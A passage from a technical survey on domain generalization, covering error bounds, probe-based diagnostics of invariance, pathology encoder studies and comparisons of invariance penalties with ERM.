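close to the true 10.5%. If the model made no mistakes in training, the term for label shares would vanish.

The 0-1 loss jumps at the decision boundary, so no finite $L$ works for it once representations move. One remedy is to count a training patch as an error if its representation lies within a distance $\gamma$ of the boundary, and to set $L=1/\gamma$. Suppose that 4% of training patches are wrong or within distance 1 of the boundary, that the label shares stay the same, and that the new hospital's representations have moved by 0.05 on average. The test error is then at most 9%. (This version is derived here.)

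Smoothness helps a deterministic encoder in this bound, because an encoder that stretches distances between inputs by at most a factor $K$ multiplies the Wasserstein distance by at most $K$. Shrinking every representation tenfold doesn't tighten the bound, because the margins shrink too.

Because nobody can compute $W_1$ for an unseen domain, Yeom and colleagues replace it with a training loss that pulls each example towards the centres of its class in other domains. Their inequality bounds the average $W_1$ by this loss, plus the scatter within classes, plus the greatest distance between any two representations. But $W_1$ can never exceed that greatest distance, so the inequality holds for any encoder, however badly its domains match. The trainable bound therefore adds nothing to the fact that a bounded loss has a maximum. (This is derived here.)

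The evidence for the training loss is empirical. On VLCS, a benchmark of four photo collections, adding the loss to ERM raised average accuracy from 77.5% to 79.6%, and the full method reached 81.0%. In runs that held out one collection, the loss on the held-out images correlated at 0.69 with the gap between test and training error. Measuring that loss used the held-out labels, which a developer doesn't have for a new hospital.

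### The expansion function

A direct way to link training domains to a new one is to assume a limit on how much a mismatch can grow. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, do this with an *expansion function* $s$. The definition, which *HYPO* (2024) restates, requires that $s$ is increasing, $s(x)\ge x$, and $s(x)$ falls to $s(0)=0$ as $x$ falls to zero. Ye and colleagues call a problem learnable if, for some such $s$, every sufficiently informative feature that varies by $x$ within classes across the training domains varies by at most $s(x)$ across all domains.

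If total variation distance measures the variation, step 1 of the proof above turns this into a simple bound. The error on each label in a new domain is at most its error in any one training domain plus $s(\kappa)$. With $s(x)=4x$, a training error of 2% on each label and $\kappa=0.03$, the test error is at most 14%. (This calculation is derived here.)

The most important condition is $s(0)=0$, which requires any informative feature that matches perfectly across the training domains to match perfectly across all domains. In the example from Mahajan and colleagues, $x_1$ matches perfectly in training, but its distributions for positives in the training and test domains don't overlap. No expansion function allows this, so the problem is not learnable under this definition if $x_1$ is among the allowed features.

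A developer with data from several hospitals can test a proposed $s$ by computing the mismatch of many features between two hospitals and checking how much it grows when a third is added. Growth beyond $s$ refutes the proposal, but growth within $s$ doesn't prove that the mismatch will stay within that limit when a fourth hospital is added.

All these bounds get worse as domains differ more in how representations relate to labels. *Chaos Is a LADDER* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) allows such differences but assumes that domains with similar styles have similar prediction rules. Its method trains a separate head for each training domain and weights the heads by how closely unlabelled images from the new domain resemble each training domain's style. One term in the error bound shrinks as $(K/E)^{1/m}$, where $E$ is the number of training domains, $K$ the number of heads in use and $m$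 the number of dimensions in which styles vary. With $K$ fixed and five such dimensions, halving this term requires 32 times as many training domains.

### When a bound is informative

The table separates what labelled training data can supply from what a developer must assume or learn from the new domain.

| Bound | From labelled training data | From the new domain, or by assumption |
|---|---|---|
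| Shui and colleagues | Balanced training error, mismatch κ | Distance ε to the nearest training domain |
| Ben-David and colleagues | Training error | Disagreement term Δ, best shared error λ |
| Wu and colleagues | Training loss, label uncertainty ρ | Change in p(z), change in p(y\|z) |
| Dong and colleagues | Training error | Random draws of domains, the information terms, lowest average error |
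| Yeom and colleagues | Training loss on each label | New label shares, movement of each class |
| Ye and colleagues | Training error, mismatch κ | Expansion function s |

Even $\kappa$ is hard to estimate. Two finite samples of representations with hundreds of coordinates will rarely share any vectors, so a direct comparison gives a total variation distance of 1. Training a classifier to tell the hospitals apart gives a lower limit on the distance, but bounding the test error from above requires an upper limit. $\kappa$ is easy to estimate if $z$ is the predicted label, since the mismatch is then the difference in error rates. But the distance to the new hospital is then also a difference in error rates, and the buyer doesn't yet know the error rate there.

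A correct bound can still be useless, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) points out for classical bounds on interpolating models. For two labels, a balanced bound is informative only below 50%, the error rate of a coin toss. With $\kappa=0.03$ and a training error of 2%, the bound of Shui and colleagues reaches 50% at $\varepsilon=0.45$.

For the ordinary error, a trivial model can be much harder to beat. At a hospital where 95% of patches are normal, a model that labels every patch normal has an error of 5%. Suppose the detector's errors are at most 1% on normal patches and 20% on tumour patches at every training hospital, and add 10 percentage points to each for the distance to the new hospital. The limits become 11% and 30%, and the overall limit is about 12%, which is worse than the trivial model's error. The limit on tumour patches is still useful, because it guarantees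 that the detector finds at least 70% of them.

On the tumour benchmark, the bound depends heavily on the allowance for the new hospital. The labels are balanced, and ERM's error on new patches from the training hospitals was 6.8%. The worked example's allowance of 0.13 for $\kappa$ and $\varepsilon$ together would have given a bound of 19.8%. The error was within this bound at the fourth hospital (15.1%) but exceeded it at the fifth (29.7%), where $\kappa$ and $\varepsilon$ must have added up to at least 0.229.

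## Measuring which condition failed

ERM's 29.7% error at the fifth hospital could arise because the encoder doesn't separate tumour from normal tissue there, or because it separates them in a way the head can't use. Galstyan and colleagues distinguish these causes by freezing the encoder and fitting new heads to its representations. This requires labelled examples from the held-out domain, so the method explains errors after they happen rather than predicting them.

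### Four errors from one encoder

The developer splits each domain's examples into one part for fitting new heads and another for counting mistakes. Every new head has the same form as the trained one, which in these networks is a single linear layer. The developer then computes four errors.

| Error | Head | Where its mistakes count |
|---|---|---|
| $e_0'$ | The trained head | Training domains |
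| $e_1'$ | The head with the lowest error on the test domains | Test domains |
| $e_2'$ | The head with the lowest error on an equal mixture of all the training and test domains | Test domains |
| $e_3'$ | The trained head | Test domains |

The first is the training error and the last is the test error. The differences between them split the test error into four components:

$$e_3' = \underbrace{e_0'}_{\text{underfitting}} + \underbrace{(e_1'-e_0')}_{\text{test inseparability}} + \underbrace{(e_2'-e_1')}_{\text{misalignment}} + \underbrace{(e_3'-e_2')}_{\text{classifier non-invariance}}$$

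- *Underfitting*: the model makes mistakes even on the training domains.
- *Test inseparability*: even a head fitted to the new hospital makes more mistakes there than the trained head makes in training, so the problem lies in the encoder.
- *Training-test misalignment*: some head separates the classes at the new hospital, but no head does so equally well while also fitting the training hospitals.
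- *Classifier non-invariance*: a head that suits both exists, but training chose a different one.

When both premises of Proposition 2 hold, all four components are zero.

### A worked case

Suppose the representation is a whole number from 1 to 5, and a head predicts one label above some threshold and the other label below it. The table counts 100 held-out patches from a training hospital and 100 from a new one. (The example is made up.)

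| | z=1 | z=2 | z=3 | z=4 | z=5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training hospital, normal | 29 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Training hospital, tumour | 1 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 29 |
| New hospital, normal | 12 | 10 | 20 | 6 | 2 |
| New hospital, tumour | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 46 |

Three thresholds matter:

| The head predicts tumour when | training error | test error | average |
|---|---|---|---|
| z is 3 or more | 2% | 30% | 16% |
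| z is 4 or more | 2% | 10% | 6% |
| z is 5 | 22% | 6% | 14% |

The first two heads perform equally well in training, because the training hospital has no patches at 3. Suppose training happened to choose the first. Then $e_0'$ is 2% and $e_3'$ is 30%. The third head is best for the new hospital, so $e_1'$ is 6%, and the second is best for the mixture, so $e_2'$ is 10%. The components are 2, 4, 4 and 20 percentage points. Two thirds of the error comes from the choice of head, and a better head could remove that part without changing the encoder.

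The split between the last two components depends on how many domains of each kind there are. If six new hospitals had the distribution in the table, the mixture would favour the third head. Misalignment would fall to zero and classifier non-invariance would rise to 24 points, even though the model and its error at each hospital would not change.

Components can also be negative. If a strong penalty had pushed training towards the third head, the four errors would be 22%, 6%, 10% and 6%, and the components would be 22, −16, 4 and −4 points. Test inseparability is negative here because a head can fit the new hospital better than the trained head fits the training hospital. Classifier non-invariance is negative because the trained head is not the best one for the training data. Galstyan and colleagues prove that it can't be negative when the trained head is the best one for the training domains.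 They also prove that misalignment is never negative, since no head can beat the best head for the test domains. For test inseparability, they prove only that it is non-negative on average over random splits into equal numbers of training and test domains, provided that training finds the encoder and head with the lowest possible training error.

### Three domain-probe metrics

To measure invariance, Galstyan and colleagues fit domain probes of the same form as the head. Each metric is the accuracy of the best probe minus the accuracy of guessing:

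- $d_0'$ uses the $n$ training domains only, where guessing is right $1/n$ of the time.
- $d_1'$ uses the $n$ training and $m$ test domains together, where guessing is right $1/(n+m)$ of the time.
- $d_2'$ uses the same domains as $d_1'$ but fits a separate probe for each label and averages their accuracies.

The worked case has only one training hospital, so $d_0'$ is zero. The best probe that ignores the labels assigns patches with $z\ge 3$ to the new hospital and is right 63% of the time, so $d_1'$ is 0.13. The best probe reaches 77% within the normal patches and 67% within the tumour patches, so $d_2'$ is 0.22.

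We can also write $d_2'$ as the sum $d_0' + (d_1'-d_0') + (d_2'-d_1')$. When the labels are balanced, $d_2'-d_1'$ can't be negative, because a probe that ignores the labels can also be used within each label. But $d_1'-d_0'$ can be negative, because the two metrics have different baselines. Suppose a probe separates two training hospitals perfectly and the new hospital is identical to the first. Then $d_0'$ is 0.5. With all three hospitals, the best probe is right two thirds of the time, so $d_1'$ is 0.33. Galstyan and colleagues avoid this in their experiments by keeping the number of domains fixed, for example by replacing one of three training hospitals with the held-out one.

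Random guessing is a fair baseline only if every domain supplies the same number of examples. *Chaos Is a LADDER* compares class-conditional probes on satellite images from 11 years with a baseline that always predicts the most common year. That baseline was right 18.8% of the time, about twice the 9.1% it would score if every year had the same number of images. The comparison excludes classes without at least 20 examples in each of at least three years, because a probe fitted to a handful of images provides little evidence.

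### From probe accuracy to a bound on the error

Class-conditional probe accuracy limits how much the error can grow. The bound below is derived here. Take one training domain $p$ and one test domain $q$, two labels that are equally common in both, and linear heads and probes. Let $a_y$ be the accuracy of the best probe among examples with label $y$, when half come from each domain. Then

$$e_{\text{test}} \;\le\; e_{\text{train}} + 2\left(\frac{a_0+a_1}{2}-\frac12\right) = e_{\text{train}}+2\,d_2'.$$

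1. Let $E_y$ be the set of representations where the head gives an example of label $y$ the wrong label. For a linear head, this set is everything on one side of a flat boundary.
2. A linear probe can use the same boundary. It guesses "test domain" inside $E_y$ and "training domain" outside, and its accuracy is $\tfrac12\,[\,q(E_y\mid y)+1-p(E_y\mid y)\,]$.
3. The best probe does at least as well, so $q(E_y\mid y)\le p(E_y\mid y)+2(a_y-\tfrac12)$.
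4. Averaging over the two labels gives the bound.

With a training error of 2% and a probe accuracy of 55% within each class, the test error is at most 2% + 10% = 12%. In the worked case, the bound is 2% + 44% = 46%, and the true error is 30%. With a training error of 2%, the bound is below the 50% error rate of a coin toss only if the probes are right less than 74% of the time.

If the probe distinguishes among $K$ domains, including the test domain, the factor 2 becomes $K$. The probe in step 2 then predicts one training domain whenever it does not predict the test domain, and the rest of the argument is the same. So if a probe beats guessing by five points among three hospitals, the error can grow by up to 15 points.

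Step 2 works only if the probe can draw every boundary that the head can. Suppose the representation is a whole number from 1 to 20. Tumour patches are spread evenly over the even values at the training hospital and over the odd values at the new one, and normal patches are the reverse. Within each class, a probe with a single threshold identifies the hospital correctly at most 55% of the time, which would suggest a test error of at most 10% for a head with no training error. But a head that can tell even numbers from odd ones has no training error and is wrong about every patch at the new hospital. A probe more flexible than the head keeps the bound valid but loosens it, because the probe also detects differences that the head can't use.

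The bound requires the accuracy of the *best* probe, but a fitted probe may be less accurate. *ODD* (2025) illustrates the risk. It estimates lower limits on accuracy in a new domain by a related kind of fitting, and in 5 of 94 cases the true accuracy was below the estimated limit.

The probes need labels from the new hospital, and the developer could also use those labels to measure the test error directly. But the bound covers every linear head on the encoder at once, including heads the developer hasn't trained yet.

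High probe accuracy does not imply a high test error. *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (2026) shows this on PACS and on a collection of office and household objects by appending the domain's name to each representation and having the head ignore it. Every prediction stays the same, but a linear probe can now recover the domain. An accurate probe also does not show that the domain dominates the representation. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) notes that a linear probe can succeed on any sufficiently rich set of features, even a random one.

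### Coloured digits: invariant in training only

Galstyan and colleagues applied these tools to seven training methods, including ERM and IRM, on two datasets. One was a version of Colored MNIST, different from the two-class version described earlier. It has five domains of about 1,200 handwritten digits each. The colours tied to the digits are random and differ between domains, so colour helps predict the digit within a domain, but the relationship changes from one domain to the next.

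Every method, even ERM with no penalty, produced representations that were invariant across the three training domains. On the held-out validation domain, the error was usually above 0.8, close to the 0.9 of random guessing among ten digits. Underfitting and test inseparability were both near zero. The encoder still separated the digits in the new domain but mapped them to different places than in the training domains, so nearly all the error was misalignment and classifier non-invariance. Checking only the training error and the training-domain probe would not have revealed this failure.

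One method avoided this failure. It penalizes statistical dependence between the representation and the domain, measured by the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). When the penalty's weight was close to 1, the representations became invariant across all the domains and misalignment nearly vanished. The test error was 0.09, the same as the training error, as expected under class-conditional invariance when the training error is small but not zero.

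With a weight of 0.1, the total error on the validation domain stayed above 0.7 throughout training. Most of this error came from underfitting at first, but the other three components gradually replaced underfitting as the model fitted the training domains. In a separate test with the HSIC penalty, larger networks fitted the training domains better but were less invariant between training and validation domains.

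### Tumour images: invariant and less separable

On the tumour benchmark, the probe metrics were almost the same with and without the held-out hospital, so invariance in training extended to the new domain. This didn't help accuracy there, and Galstyan and colleagues found no correlation between $d_1'$ and the error at the held-out hospital. On the digits benchmark, the correlation was about 0.4 to 0.5 for most methods.

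For the models that performed well, test inseparability was the largest component of the error at the fourth hospital. It varied widely between runs and from one pass through the data to the next. Early in training, when the probes could still tell the hospitals apart, inseparability was fairly stable, and most of the error at the fifth hospital was classifier non-invariance. After a few passes, the hospitals became harder to distinguish, even under plain ERM, and inseparability began to fluctuate. The researchers say the causal link between these two changes is unclear.

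If representations are good early in training and get worse later, freezing the encoder may help. One experiment tested this by freezing an encoder pretrained with BYOL on unlabelled everyday photographs and training only a linear head on the tumour data.

| Training method | Encoder | Error at fourth hospital | Error at fifth hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Trained from scratch | 0.164 | 0.287 |
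| ERM | Frozen | 0.138 | 0.077 |
| ERM without weight decay | Frozen | 0.097 | 0.070 |
| Spectral decoupling | Frozen | 0.111 | 0.070 |
| GroupDRO | Frozen | 0.140 | 0.078 |
| IRM | Frozen | 0.147 | 0.081 |
| Refitted head (estimate) | Frozen | 0.123 | 0.062 |

Weight decay penalizes large weights, spectral decoupling penalizes confident outputs, and GroupDRO minimizes the loss on the worst training domain. With the frozen encoder, probes easily distinguished the hospitals, yet ERM's error at the fifth hospital fell from 0.287 to between 0.070 and 0.077. So low error did not require invariance.

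The comparison does not isolate the effect of freezing. The frozen encoder also had a different architecture and had been pretrained on a large collection of photographs, while the other started from random weights. A fairer test would include the same pretrained network with its encoder unfrozen.

The fifth hospital was much harder than the fourth for the network trained from scratch, but easier than the fourth for every frozen model. Whether the fifth hospital is "further from the training data" therefore depends on the encoder.

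The last row shows how rough the estimated optima are. ERM without weight decay had an error of 0.097 at the fourth hospital, while the supposedly optimal refitted head had 0.123, so the estimated classifier non-invariance is −0.026. Galstyan and colleagues attribute this to fitting the new heads with logistic regression, which may miss the best head because it minimizes a smooth loss instead of the number of mistakes. They label these figures $e_2'$ in their table but call them $e_1'$ in their text. If they are $e_2'$, a second explanation is possible, because a trained head that isn't optimal on the training domains can have a lower error than $e_2'$ even when $e_2'$ is estimated accurately.

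### Choosing a model on a held-out hospital

Developers often choose between models by their accuracy on a held-out validation domain, which works only if that accuracy correlates with accuracy in the next new domain. Galstyan and colleagues compared validation and test accuracy after each pass through the training data. On the coloured digits, the correlation was 0.98 with the HSIC penalty, 0.80 for DeepCORAL (which matches means and covariances across domains), 0.73 for spectral decoupling and 0.31 for DANN (which trains the encoder to defeat a domain probe). On the tumour data, accuracy at the fourth hospital (validation) had essentially no correlation with accuracy at the fifth (test).

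The results for the frozen models look more encouraging, because the five methods rank in the same order by error at both hospitals, apart from a tie. These are only five results on one encoder, but they fit the finding that inseparability, which comes from the encoder, was the unstable part of the error.

These results come from two datasets. One is artificial, and the other, the tumour data, has only two unseen hospitals. The researchers looked at the fifth hospital during their analysis, which they admit breaks the usual rule against examining test data. They also always used the model from the last training pass, and IRM's training often failed outright. The experiments date from 2021 and used networks that are small by current standards, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest, but the procedure applies to any encoder.

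### Diagnostic studies from 2025 and 2026

Recent work in pathology starts from large pretrained encoders, and the medical centre an image came from is nearly always easy to predict from their features. De Jong and colleagues fitted linear probes to ten of these encoders. The probes identified the centre with 99.3% accuracy and the cancer type with 83.0% for Phikon-v2, compared with 95.6% and 71.3% for UNI, and 69.2% and 48.6% for the weakest encoder. The two accuracies tended to rise together, so the researchers question whether the cancer-type predictions partly relied on features of the centre. Such reliance would not have shown up as an error, because the test images came from the same five centres as the training images.

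When every probe is close to 100%, a finer measure is needed. Grisi and colleagues ask which signal is stronger when hospital and diagnosis compete. For each patch, let $d_{\text{same}}$ be the average distance to the five nearest patches with the same label from other hospitals, and $d_{\text{opp}}$ the average distance to the five nearest with the opposite label from the same hospital. Their margin is

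$$\frac{d_{\text{opp}}-d_{\text{same}}}{d_{\text{opp}}+d_{\text{same}}},$$

which is positive when diagnosis matters more than hospital. On Camelyon images, the encoders Virchow2 and Hibou-L both allowed tumour to be predicted with at least 97% accuracy, and the hospital with 96% and 100%. But their median margins were 0.20 and −0.44. At 0.20, the opposite-label patches are 1.5 times as far away as the same-label ones, and at −0.44 they are only 0.39 times as far. The margin was zero or negative for 13% of patches with Virchow2 and for 99% with Hibou-L.

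They then trained linear heads on data in which hospital and diagnosis were increasingly correlated, and measured how much accuracy each head lost. Encoders with higher margins lost less, with a rank correlation of 0.88 at hospitals seen in training and 0.64 at unseen ones. The accuracy of probes that predicted the hospital was strongly negatively correlated with the margin (−0.94), so it would also have predicted much of the loss.

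This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that probe accuracy was unrelated to test error on the tumour benchmark. One likely reason is that each hospital in that benchmark had equal numbers of tumour and normal patches, so a head gained little from information about the hospital. The studies also made different comparisons, one across many encoders and the other across successive versions of a few models.

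Outside pathology, the relation between domain distance and accuracy is moderate. *PAS* (2026) compares a distance based on a domain probe with accuracy after domain adaptation, for 12 pairs of image styles. Closer pairs tended to have higher accuracy, with a correlation of 0.50 for one network and 0.30 for another. A probe can't predict accuracy much better than this, because it gives the same distance in both directions, while accuracy depends on the direction. The first network was 55.3% accurate when adapted from sketches to photographs and 41.0% from photographs to sketches.

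Other studies refit the head. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Preserved-but-Misaligned Representations in Non-IID FedAvg* (2025), several parties train a shared model on dissimilar data. To test whether the head is at fault, the study retrains it on 200 examples, 20 per class, and the new head recovers class information that the original fails to use. A new hospital could probably label that many examples. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) trained many image networks to over 99% training accuracy and found that some geometric properties of the training representations predicted how well a new linear head would do on another dataset. Accuracy on the original task predicted this only weakly. The other dataset had different classes, so the result concerns separability and does not cover misalignment or the choice of head.

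Newer results show that invariance need not reduce separability as it did in the 2021 experiments, at least at hospitals whose images are available for measurement. They use a robustness index, which counts two groups among each image's nearest neighbours, those of the same class from another hospital and those of another class from the same hospital. The index is the first group's share of the two combined. According to the summary in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) found that the index ranged from 0.463 to 0.877 across 20 encoders. Standardizing the stains and correcting the representations together did not eliminate the loss of accuracy between hospitals. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) retrained the encoders themselves.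 The index rose for every encoder, by between 0.048 and 0.366, with the largest gains on Camelyon, while how well an image's neighbours predicted its class changed only slightly.

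## Deciding how strongly to enforce invariance

Methods that pursue invariance minimize a sum of two terms,

$$\text{training loss}\;+\;\lambda\times\text{mismatch between the training domains},$$

and the developer has to choose the weight $\lambda$. At $\lambda=0$ the method is ERM, and the encoder can use anything that distinguishes the hospitals. As $\lambda$ grows, the encoder removes those differences, and at some point it starts to remove information about the diagnosis too. Proposition 2 needs zero training error and exact class-conditional invariance together, but a low sum doesn't guarantee either.

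In principle no compromise is necessary. Without label noise, an encoder that outputs the true label has no mismatch and allows zero training error, so it is the best choice at every weight. In practice, training has to find such an encoder, and a large weight favours a useless one. A constant encoder has no mismatch either, and with two equally common labels its cross-entropy loss is $\log 2$, or 0.69. Suppose the best encoder that training can otherwise find has a loss of 0.05 and a mismatch of 0.1. The constant encoder then has the lower sum for any $\lambda$ above 6.4. (This calculation is derived here.)

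### Six weights on PACS

A 2026 experiment in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* shows both ends of the trade-off. The paper's method, MESSI, feeds the encoder's output to several small networks (*experts*) and penalizes differences in $p(z\mid y)$ between training domains. The table gives the results for six penalty weights on one split of PACS. Within each class, the probe classified examples by training domain. There are three training domains, so guessing is right a third of the time.

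| Weight λ | Class-conditional mismatch | Probe accuracy | Accuracy on the new domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0548 | 93.4% | 89.2% |
| 0.001 | 0.0262 | 92.5% | 89.2% |
| 0.01 | 0.0251 | 89.5% | 91.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.0219 | 80.1% | 89.2% |
| 1 | 0.0211 | 75.5% | 84.1% |
| 10 | 0.0011 | 34.6% | 16.1% |

Mismatch and probe accuracy fall with each increase in the weight, but accuracy on the new domain peaks at a weight of 0.01 and drops at 10 to close to the 14.3% expected from guessing among seven classes. At that weight, the encoder has apparently discarded information about the classes as well as the domains. Training error would confirm this, but the sweep doesn't include it.

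Even at the best weight, the probe identifies the domain 89.5% of the time. The representation is therefore far from class-conditionally invariant, so Proposition 2 can't explain the 91.7% accuracy.

The two measures of invariance also give different estimates of the penalty's effect. A weight of 0.001 halved the mismatch but lowered probe accuracy by only one point, possibly because the mismatch depends on the scale of the representation. An encoder can shrink every distance by shrinking its outputs, and the head can compensate by enlarging its weights. Developers should therefore monitor probe accuracy as well as the penalty.

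The evidence for the peak is weaker than the evidence for the collapse. Every accuracy in the last column matches a whole number of correct answers out of 409 (365, 375, 344 or 66), which suggests a test set of that size. If so, the gain from 89.2% to 91.7% is ten images. (This inference is made here.)

### More domains to match

Each extra training domain adds more distributions for the encoder to match. Theorem 3.4 in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances* states that if the best encoder for each set of domains is exactly invariant, adding domains can't increase the information the best encoder carries about the label. The information can stay the same, as it does whenever an invariant encoder can be perfectly accurate on all the domains.

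To test this, the researchers used handwritten digits with different rotations and colours. As with the earlier coloured digits, shape could predict the label at most 75% of the time. Colour was uninformative in the new domain. They trained on between 3 and 17 domains, keeping the total number of images fixed, and used the CORAL penalty, which matches means and covariances across domains. With a penalty weight of 1, accuracy peaked at 72.0% with nine domains and was 69.4% with 17. With a weight of 500, it peaked at 67.7% with 11 domains and fell to 59.8% with 17.

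A strong penalty was therefore worse than a weak one, especially with many domains. But the experiment did not test a weight of zero, so it doesn't show whether a weak penalty was better than none. Each domain also supplied fewer images as the number of domains grew, which could explain part of the decline.

The paper illustrates the loss of information with four domains and two features. The first feature equals the label in domains 1 and 2 and is noise in domains 3 and 4, and the second feature does the reverse. The paper concludes that an invariant representation must give up at least one of them, which is not quite right. If labels and features are $+1$ or $-1$ and the noise is a fair coin toss, the sum of the two features is class-conditionally invariant and uses both. In all four domains, the sum is 2 or 0 with equal probability for positives, and −2 or 0 with equal probability for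 negatives.

A head that receives this sum is wrong 25% of the time. No other classifier that sees only the two features has a lower average error over the four domains, whether it is invariant or not. The invariant classifier is at a disadvantage only if the new domain resembles one pair more than the other. In a domain like the first two, for example, the first feature alone would make no mistakes. (This analysis is derived here.)

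MESSI is designed to avoid unnecessary matching. A *router* sets how much each expert contributes for each image, and the penalty compares two domains mainly where the same expert handles the same class in both. On PACS, the experts' accuracy was 89.1% with no penalty and 87.1% when the penalty covered every pair of domains. With pairs chosen by the router, it was 89.0%, about the same as with no penalty. Accuracy rose to 90.9% only after the researchers also trained the router to make decisive choices and use all the experts.

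### Comparisons with ERM

The finding that ERM is hard to beat goes back to *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021), which introduced the DomainBed test suite. No method consistently outperformed ERM when the settings for every method were chosen under the same rules. In 2025, Vuong and colleagues reported a similar result on five DomainBed datasets.

| Method | VLCS | PACS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Average | Average without DomainNet |
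|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.5* | 85.5 | 66.5 | 46.1 | 40.9 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| IRM | 78.5 | 83.5 | 64.3 | 47.6 | 33.9 | 61.6 | 68.5 |
| DANN | 78.6 | 83.6 | 65.9 | 46.7 | 38.3 | 62.6 | 68.7 |
| CDANN | 77.5 | 82.6 | 65.8 | 45.8 | 38.3 | 62.0 | 67.9 |
| SRA | 76.4 | 86.3 | 66.4 | 49.5 | 44.5 | 64.6 | 69.7 |
| SWAD | 79.1 | 88.1 | 70.6 | 50.0 | 46.5 | 66.9 | 72.0 |
| SWAD with CDANN | 79.3 | 87.7 | 70.4 | 50.7 | 45.7 | 66.8 | 72.0 |
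| SWAD with SRA | 79.4 | 88.7 | 72.1 | 51.6 | 47.6 | 67.9 | 73.0 |

*The paper prints 73.5 here, but the row's average of 63.3 requires 77.5, which is also the figure Yeom and colleagues give for ERM on VLCS. With 73.5, ERM's average would be 62.5, slightly below DANN's.

CDANN applies DANN's adversarial training within each class. Neither method beats ERM on average. Most of ERM's lead comes from DomainNet, which has six image styles and hundreds of classes. On the other four datasets, ERM, IRM, DANN and CDANN are within about a point of one another. A class-conditional penalty is hard to estimate on DomainNet because, as *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances* points out, most classes are absent from any small batch of training images.

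Vuong and colleagues' own method, subspace representation alignment (SRA), groups inputs by the model's predictions and matches $p(z)$ across domains within each group. If the model is optimal on every training domain, the label proportions within a group are the same in every domain, so matching doesn't force the errors that label shift would otherwise cause. If the model also predicts every training label correctly and with certainty, each group is a single class, and SRA requires the same thing as CDANN. (This equivalence is derived here.) In that case, SRA's lead of 2.6 points must come from how training reaches the condition. In Vuong and colleagues' table, SRA is slightly behind ERM on OfficeHome and, once ERM's figure is corrected, on VLCS, although they say it beats every baseline on every dataset.

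SWAD averages the network's weights over part of training and has no invariance penalty. It improves on ERM by 3.6 points, nearly three times SRA's gain. Adding CDANN to SWAD makes almost no difference, while adding SRA raises the average by one point.

Results for invariance methods also vary more between papers than results for ERM. The comparison by Vuong and colleagues and *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances* have four datasets in common. On these, ERM with ResNet-50 averages 59.8% in both papers, while IRM averages 57.3% in the first and 52.2% in the second, and DANN averages 58.6% and 52.2%. The choice of penalty weight may explain part of this variation. A buyer who reads that a method "beats IRM" should check whether it also beats ERM.

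The choice of network can matter as much as the choice of method. In *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances*, replacing ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, raised ERM's average accuracy over the same four datasets from 59.8% to 61.9%, matching the best ResNet-50 method in the comparison. However, its accuracy on TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife photographs, fell from 47.2% to 42.0%.

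Both networks are small by 2026 standards, so these comparisons don't settle whether a penalty helps a large pretrained model. The closest evidence is the pathology work in the previous section, where retraining large encoders to be invariant to stain and scanner made them more robust with little effect on class information.

### What invariance costs

*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why ERM often performs best on realistic benchmarks. First, the available training domains usually don't reveal which features are invariant. Second, even when they do, those features alone may predict the label poorly in the target domain.

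*Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares two ideal classifiers to study this second problem. The first has the lowest error in the new domain among all available classifiers. The second has the lowest error there among classifiers built on *conditionally invariant components*, which are features whose distribution for each label is the same in every training domain and the new one. The difference between the two errors is the accuracy lost by requiring invariance.

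A simplified version of the two-feature model from Wald and colleagues shows how this price depends on the new hospital. For a label $y=\pm1$, let the cell shape be $y$ plus standard normal noise and the stain be $\theta y$ plus independent noise of the same size. The model was trained where $\theta=1$ and scores each patch by shape plus $w$ times stain. A stronger penalty, informed by hospitals with other values of $\theta$, would push $w$ towards zero. The error is $Q\big((1+w\theta)/\sqrt{1+w^2}\big)$, with $Q$ as before. (This example is derived here.)

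| Weight on the stain | error at θ = 1 | error at θ = 0 | error at θ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 1 (best in training) | 7.9% | 24.0% | 50.0% |
| w = 0.5 | 9.0% | 18.6% | 32.7% |
| w = 0 (invariant) | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |

Full invariance raises error by 8 points if the new hospital is like the training hospitals and lowers it by 34 points if the stain's relation to the diagnosis reverses. If 80% of new hospitals have $\theta=1$ and the rest have $\theta=-1$, the average error is 16.3% with no invariance, 13.7% with partial invariance and 15.9% with full invariance. A moderate penalty can therefore give a lower average error than either extreme, even when the encoder discards no information by accident.

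Enforcing invariance sacrifices less accuracy when there are more invariant features. With four shape measurements as informative as the first, the invariant classifier has an error of 2.3%, compared with 1.3% for the best classifier at $\theta=1$. Wu and colleagues likewise expect the gap to be small when there are enough conditionally invariant components.

An invariant model can also be used to check a more accurate one. Suppose the invariant model misclassifies at most 5% of each class in training. If its invariance extends to the new hospital, its error there is also at most 5%. If the other model disagrees with it on 30% of unlabelled patches from that hospital, the other model must be wrong on at least 25%. Wu and colleagues prove a result of this kind, which lets a developer detect some failures without target labels. The check relies on the first model being invariant at the new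 hospital.

### Keeping only part of the relationship fixed

Another way to lower the price is to require less. Goddard and Xiang (2026), in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*, allow the probability of a label to change between domains, as long as the change passes through a quantity that can be estimated without labels:

$$p_e(y\mid x)=\rho_y\big(x,\psi_e(x)\big).$$

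The function $\rho_y$ is the same in every domain $e$, so the developer can learn it from labelled training data. The function $\psi_e$ differs between domains but doesn't involve the label, so unlabelled data from the new domain are enough to estimate it.

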